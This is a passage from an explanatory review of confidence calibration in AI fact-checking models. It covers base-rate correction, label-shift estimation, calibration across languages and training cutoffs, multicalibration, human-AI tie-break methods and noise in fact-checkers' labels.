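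A chatbot should ideally sound hesitant only when it is likely to be wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this by ranking small open models' answers by confidence and rewording the least confident ones to sound uncertain. They used three measures of confidence: token probability, stated confidence and P(True). They measured how well raters could tell whether an answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

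In most cases, rewording all of the answers or none of them worked best, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. If confidence had identified which answers to reword, rewording only some should have worked better. The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for that. Rewording might still help with a model whose confidence has a high AUROC.

The raters in this test were language models, not people. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of 19 students, but only on mathematics problems and without the reworded answers, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to hesitant wording in a fact-check.

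Adding new information worked better than changing the tone. A stronger model checked the individual statements in each answer, and a rewritten version marked the doubtful ones. These marks raised the raters' scores by 0.026 to 0.086 on factual questions, which fits the finding that people benefit from quoted evidence.

Highlighting the words behind a prediction adds less, because it only shows what influenced the model. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) found that people's final answers matched wrong AI advice about 61% of the time with or without such highlights. Some of those people may have held the wrong view before they saw the advice.

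### Using confidence without showing it

None of these experiments compared calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones on the same verdicts, so they can't show how much calibration helps a reader. Many of the mistakes they found would remain even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. For example, an editor who accepts every verdict shown at 0.85 will still accept some wrong ones, whereas software with a threshold of 0.95 would send all of those verdicts to a reviewer.

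Another option is to hide the AI's verdict until a person has judged the claim. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this with existing judgments from ten datasets, including the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues. The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

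The advantage came from cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, showing the advice worked better, because people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. The separate judgments did better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong.

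People in these datasets relied on the AI too little, but the raters at Google DeepMind relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. This may be partly because of when each group saw the AI's output. In some of the ten datasets, people gave their own answer first and may have been reluctant to change it, while the Google DeepMind raters saw the model's output from the start.

If people and the AI make mistakes independently, the accuracy of the tie-break method is

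h × m + h² × (1 − m) + h × m × (1 − h)

where h is a person's accuracy and m is the AI's. With the Google DeepMind figures of 0.751 and 0.877, this gives 89.2%, almost the same as the 89.3% from sending the least confident sentences to people. The estimate is probably too high, since those raters also did worse on the sentences that the model found hard.

The tie-break would take about 2,500 human judgments for the 1,918 sentences, compared with about 1,540 when people check only the sentences where the model is least confident, so an informative confidence score saves many judgments. A newsroom could still use the tie-break when a model's scores are uninformative, as when nearly every verdict gets 0.95, because the tie-break doesn't use confidence scores.

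## Does calibration hold for new claims, other languages and other mixes of true and false?

Calibration depends on both the model and the claims it checks. A model whose verdicts at 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten on last year's political claims can be overconfident about this week's health rumours simply because the new claims are harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

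### Correcting for a different base rate

The base rate, the share of claims in a stream that are false, also affects what a score means. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is false are the product of two factors:

odds of false = (P(what the model sees | false) / P(what the model sees | true)) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

The second factor is called the prior odds. If only the base rate changes, the first factor stays the same, so

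new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a developer calibrates a model on claims of which half are false, and the model gives a new claim a 0.80 probability of being false. The odds that the claim is false are 0.80/0.20 = 4, based on prior odds of 1. If the claim instead comes from a stream where one claim in ten is false, the prior odds are 1/9. The odds that the claim is false become 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 0.31, so the better verdict is now "true".

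Claims that look true move the other way, so a 0.80 probability of being true becomes 0.97. Without the correction, the model's "false" verdicts are overconfident on the new stream and its "true" verdicts are underconfident, so a single temperature can't fix both. To be 95% sure that a claim is false, the newsroom would now need an old score of at least 0.994.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, state the assumption behind this formula. Only the proportions of true and false claims may change, and each kind must look the same as before. Their example is an epidemic, where more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. The assumption is less likely to hold for news, because fact-checkers tend to pick true claims that sound doubtful, while most true claims in ordinary news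 are dull. If fewer true claims look suspicious in the new stream, 0.31 is too low.

The developer may not know the new base rate, but can estimate it without labels by a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every score in the new stream with the formula.
3. Use the average corrected probability of "false" as the new base rate.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

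Suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.20, and 26% of the new claims get 0.80. The estimated share of true claims goes from 0.50 to 0.36, then 0.27, and settles at 0.10. If an overconfident model had given the same claims 0.95 and 0.05, the estimate would settle at 0.23, so the scores need calibrating first. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often wasn't enough for this, and that adding a separate shift for each label, which with two labels is Platt scaling, worked better. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the model also has to be reasonably accurate.

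### Fact-check archives and ordinary news

Researchers usually test fact-checking models on claims that professionals have already checked, and most of those are false. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gathered claims from 250 fact-checking organisations through a Google search tool. Of those with a clear rating, 125,215 were false and 12,178 were true, so 91% were false. A program that always answered "false" with 91% confidence would be calibrated on this archive.

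False claims are much rarer in what people normally read. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), professional fact-checkers labelled nearly 12,000 posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They excluded posts unrelated to public affairs. The share of false or misleading posts ranged from 5.0% in Spanish to 17.5% in French, and from 1.3% on LinkedIn to 20.1% on TikTok. Even these figures may overstate the share in ordinary news, because about half of the search terms used to find posts were ambiguous or linked to misinformation.

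The difference can make a system that looks good on an archive unreliable elsewhere. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated for how misleading they were. At one threshold, the model flagged 92% of the false and mostly false claims but cleared only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. About 95% of its "false" verdicts were right, because 91% of the claims were false. If 10% of the claims had been false and the model's two rates had stayed the same, only 18% of those verdicts would have been right.

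A good AUROC doesn't rule out this problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news detector on topics that weren't in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.987, but about 30% of the items it flagged as fake were genuine. The detector still ranked articles well, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

### Nine models and 47 languages

Qazi and colleagues drew 5,000 claims in 47 languages from their archive, 2,967 false and 2,033 true. They tested nine models that are now old, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and gave them no web search. Three of the four prompts were plain questions in the claim's language, such as "Is this true?". The fourth told the model in detailed English instructions to act as a professional fact-checker. Human annotators sorted the free-text answers into "true", "false" and "other", and counted hedged answers such as "likely true"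 as "other".

These are the results for three of the models with the fact-checker prompt. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Claims answered | Selective accuracy | Wrong verdicts per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | about 60% | about 35 |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 89% | 4 |

The smaller models generally answered more often and were wrong more often. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. They measure a model's confidence by the share of claims it answers, partly because stated confidence is unreliable and token probabilities work poorly for free text.

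That share is only a proxy. "Likely true" counts as no answer, although it may express a confidence of 0.8. "Partly true", which a model can say with complete certainty, also counts as no answer, as does a reply that the model has no access to recent news. The prompt also has a large effect. When asked "Is this false?", Mistral 7B gave a definite answer to 40% of claims, less often than GPT-4o (44%). With the fact-checker prompt, it gave one to 98%, although that prompt told it to answer only when absolutely certain.

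GPT-4o answered 38% of the claims and got 89% of those right. This doesn't show that it is underconfident, because the share of claims a model answers isn't a prediction of how many answers will be right. A perfectly calibrated model could produce the same figures if it answered only when its confidence was high.

Newer models don't clearly show the pattern. o1-preview answered far more than GPT-4o with only slightly lower accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' citation test, described earlier, all twelve main models gave a verdict on at least 97% of the references, so the larger ones no longer withheld many verdicts. Small models can still be much less useful, since the small open models in that test called more than 95% of the references fake. But small models don't always guess, as the results for the tiny LFM3-1.7B on the test of factual recall show.

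### Other languages and regions

In the 47-language study, the main effect of switching from English to other languages was fewer answers. With the plain questions, GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 57% of claims in English, 41% in Portuguese, 32% in Spanish and 30% in Hindi. Selective accuracy in Portuguese and Hindi fell by at most 4.3%. The comparison is not exact because the share of true claims also varied, as some languages had too few to balance the false ones.

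The regional comparison used 1,000 claims from the Global North and 1,000 from the Global South, each set split equally between true and false. GPT-4o answered 51% of the northern claims and 22% of the southern ones. Its selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the claims it answered, was 3.9% lower for the southern claims, which could be due to chance. For five other models, the drop was between 6.2% and 12.1%. A newsroom in the Global South would therefore have more claims to check by hand and, with most of these models, less reliable verdicts on the rest.

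Studies that measure calibration directly find large differences between models. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3's calibration error was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in 14 other languages, where the model tended to be underconfident. Qwen3, whose training covered 119 languages, had errors of 0.121 in English and 0.137 in the other languages. But AUROC was lower outside English for all eight families. Qwen3's was 0.82 in English and 0.73 in the other languages.

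A model can have a low calibration error in another language and still be poor at telling true statements from false ones. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored true and false statements in eight languages by comparing the probability a model gives each statement when the prompt calls it factual and when it calls it non-factual. The calibration error was lower in Hindi (0.06) than in English (0.16), but the AUROC was only 0.58 in Hindi, against 0.78 in English. The Hindi Brier score was 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

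Fitting a separate correction for each language brings a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but doesn't increase the number of verdicts reliable enough to publish. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on academic questions, using seven open models. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Platt scaling for each language reduced calibration error but left that share unchanged, because it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence.

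It isn't clear how much of this gap in AUROC comes from language itself. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages. The experiment can't show whether the models' confidence is less informative in those languages or the questions are harder for them there.

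### Claims newer than the training data

Qazi and colleagues also compared 2,424 claims from before September 2021 with 2,112 from after November 2023, when the training data of all nine models had ended. Selective accuracy fell on the newer claims. The smaller models answered fewer of them, which limited their errors, but the larger models gave wrong verdicts on a bigger share of all claims. Performance was still broadly similar in the two periods, perhaps because false claims often follow familiar patterns.

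A model's official cutoff date is a poor guide to where its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, on financial events. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know about events until early 2023. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a gradual decline instead of a sharp drop at the cutoff, possibly because newer guidelines appear less often in training text. Using search only for claims dated after the cutoff would therefore miss many earlier claims that need it.

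In the citation test, eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models, which had the latest training cutoffs, flagged only 7% and 12%. They may have seen those papers in training. If so, they too will do worse on papers published after their cutoffs.

Outdated knowledge and missing knowledge may also need different treatment. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) separates them in a test set built from 10,866 claims. A model trained before a change of prime minister can be confidently wrong about who holds the office now, whereas missing knowledge of an event is at least a reason for low confidence. A developer who tests only on unfamiliar events could miss the errors caused by outdated knowledge, which are more dangerous.

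### Multicalibration

A fact-checker can be calibrated overall but overconfident about health and underconfident about sport. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out for every group g on a chosen list:

P(verdict is correct | confidence = c and the claim is in g) = c, for every c

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can calibrate each one separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out. But a Hindi claim about vaccines belongs to a language group and a topic group, and correcting one can upset the other. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a procedure that handles the overlap:

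1. Round the confidences to a grid, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every group and every confidence level, measure the gap between the share of right verdicts and the confidence.
3. Find the combination with the largest value of (share of all verdicts) × gap², and replace the confidence of those verdicts with their measured accuracy.
4. Round again, and repeat until the error in every group is within a set tolerance.

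Apart from rounding, each change lowers the Brier score on the labelled claims by the value in step 3, so the procedure can't return to an earlier state. It can still overfit, because some combinations contain very few verdicts. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting wider ranges of confidence together, using a Platt-like curve instead of a constant, and stopping when the Brier score on separate claims no longer improves.

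Multicalibration's gains over ordinary correction were small in tests of four older models. On the academic questions of MMLU, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction, 0.228 after a single Platt-like correction for all questions and 0.225 after the improved version of multicalibration. The basic version scored 0.252, worse than the single correction.

Better groups can help more. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used a language model to label features of the written reasoning, such as whether it revises an earlier claim. Their example is a set of answers about computer security that looked calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%:

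| Reasoning | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 76% | 50% |
| Doesn't | 76% | 91% |

Multicalibration can separate these two groups, but no function of the confidence alone could. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier error of a score for Qwen3-8B's answers by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets.

A fact-checker could also group claims by language and topic. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't cover prompts designed to fool the system. A different mix of true and false claims can also break calibration in every group at once, just as it can break conformal guarantees.

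### The limits of fact-checkers' labels

All of these methods treat the fact-checkers' labels as correct. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A model that is right on 95% of its verdicts will then match the labels on only 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of them. A correction fitted to those labels would lower the model's confidence to 0.905, and a newsroom with a threshold of 0.95 would stop publishing verdicts that actually meet it.

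Professional labels contain errors and disagreements. In the study of social media posts, junior fact-checkers labelled the whole sample and senior ones independently reviewed a fifth of it. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used those reviews to adjust the other labels, the estimated share of false posts on French YouTube rose from 10.9% to 15.0%. That raises the prior odds that a post is false by nearly half, so errors in the labels also carry over into the base-rate correction.

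Many tests leave out the hardest labels. After removing duplicates, Qazi and colleagues dropped 43% of their roughly 241,500 claims because the ratings weren't clearly true or false. This makes scoring simpler, but newsrooms still have to check claims that are "misleading" or "lack context". If a model's confidence is calibrated on the remaining 57%, an editor can't use it to judge how reliable a "true" or "false" verdict is on one of these claims.

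Merging the middle ratings into "true" and "false" has its own drawback, because the result depends on which of them count as true. Kim and colleagues had to decide whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a fake reference. Counting such references as real put a simple rule-based checker ahead of a two-stage system that had caught more fakes.

Claims about breaking news have no settled label yet. On the day of an explosion, "not enough evidence" may be the right verdict on a claim about its cause, even if investigators confirm the claim a month later. Scoring the verdict against the later finding would count proper caution as an error. A newsroom can save each verdict with its confidence, its date and the evidence available at the time, and have a fact-checker judge the verdict against that evidence. For "true" and "false" verdicts, it can also check them against the outcome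 later, as weather forecasters do. The claims that are settled quickly are probably the easier ones, so the first results are likely to make the system look better than it is.
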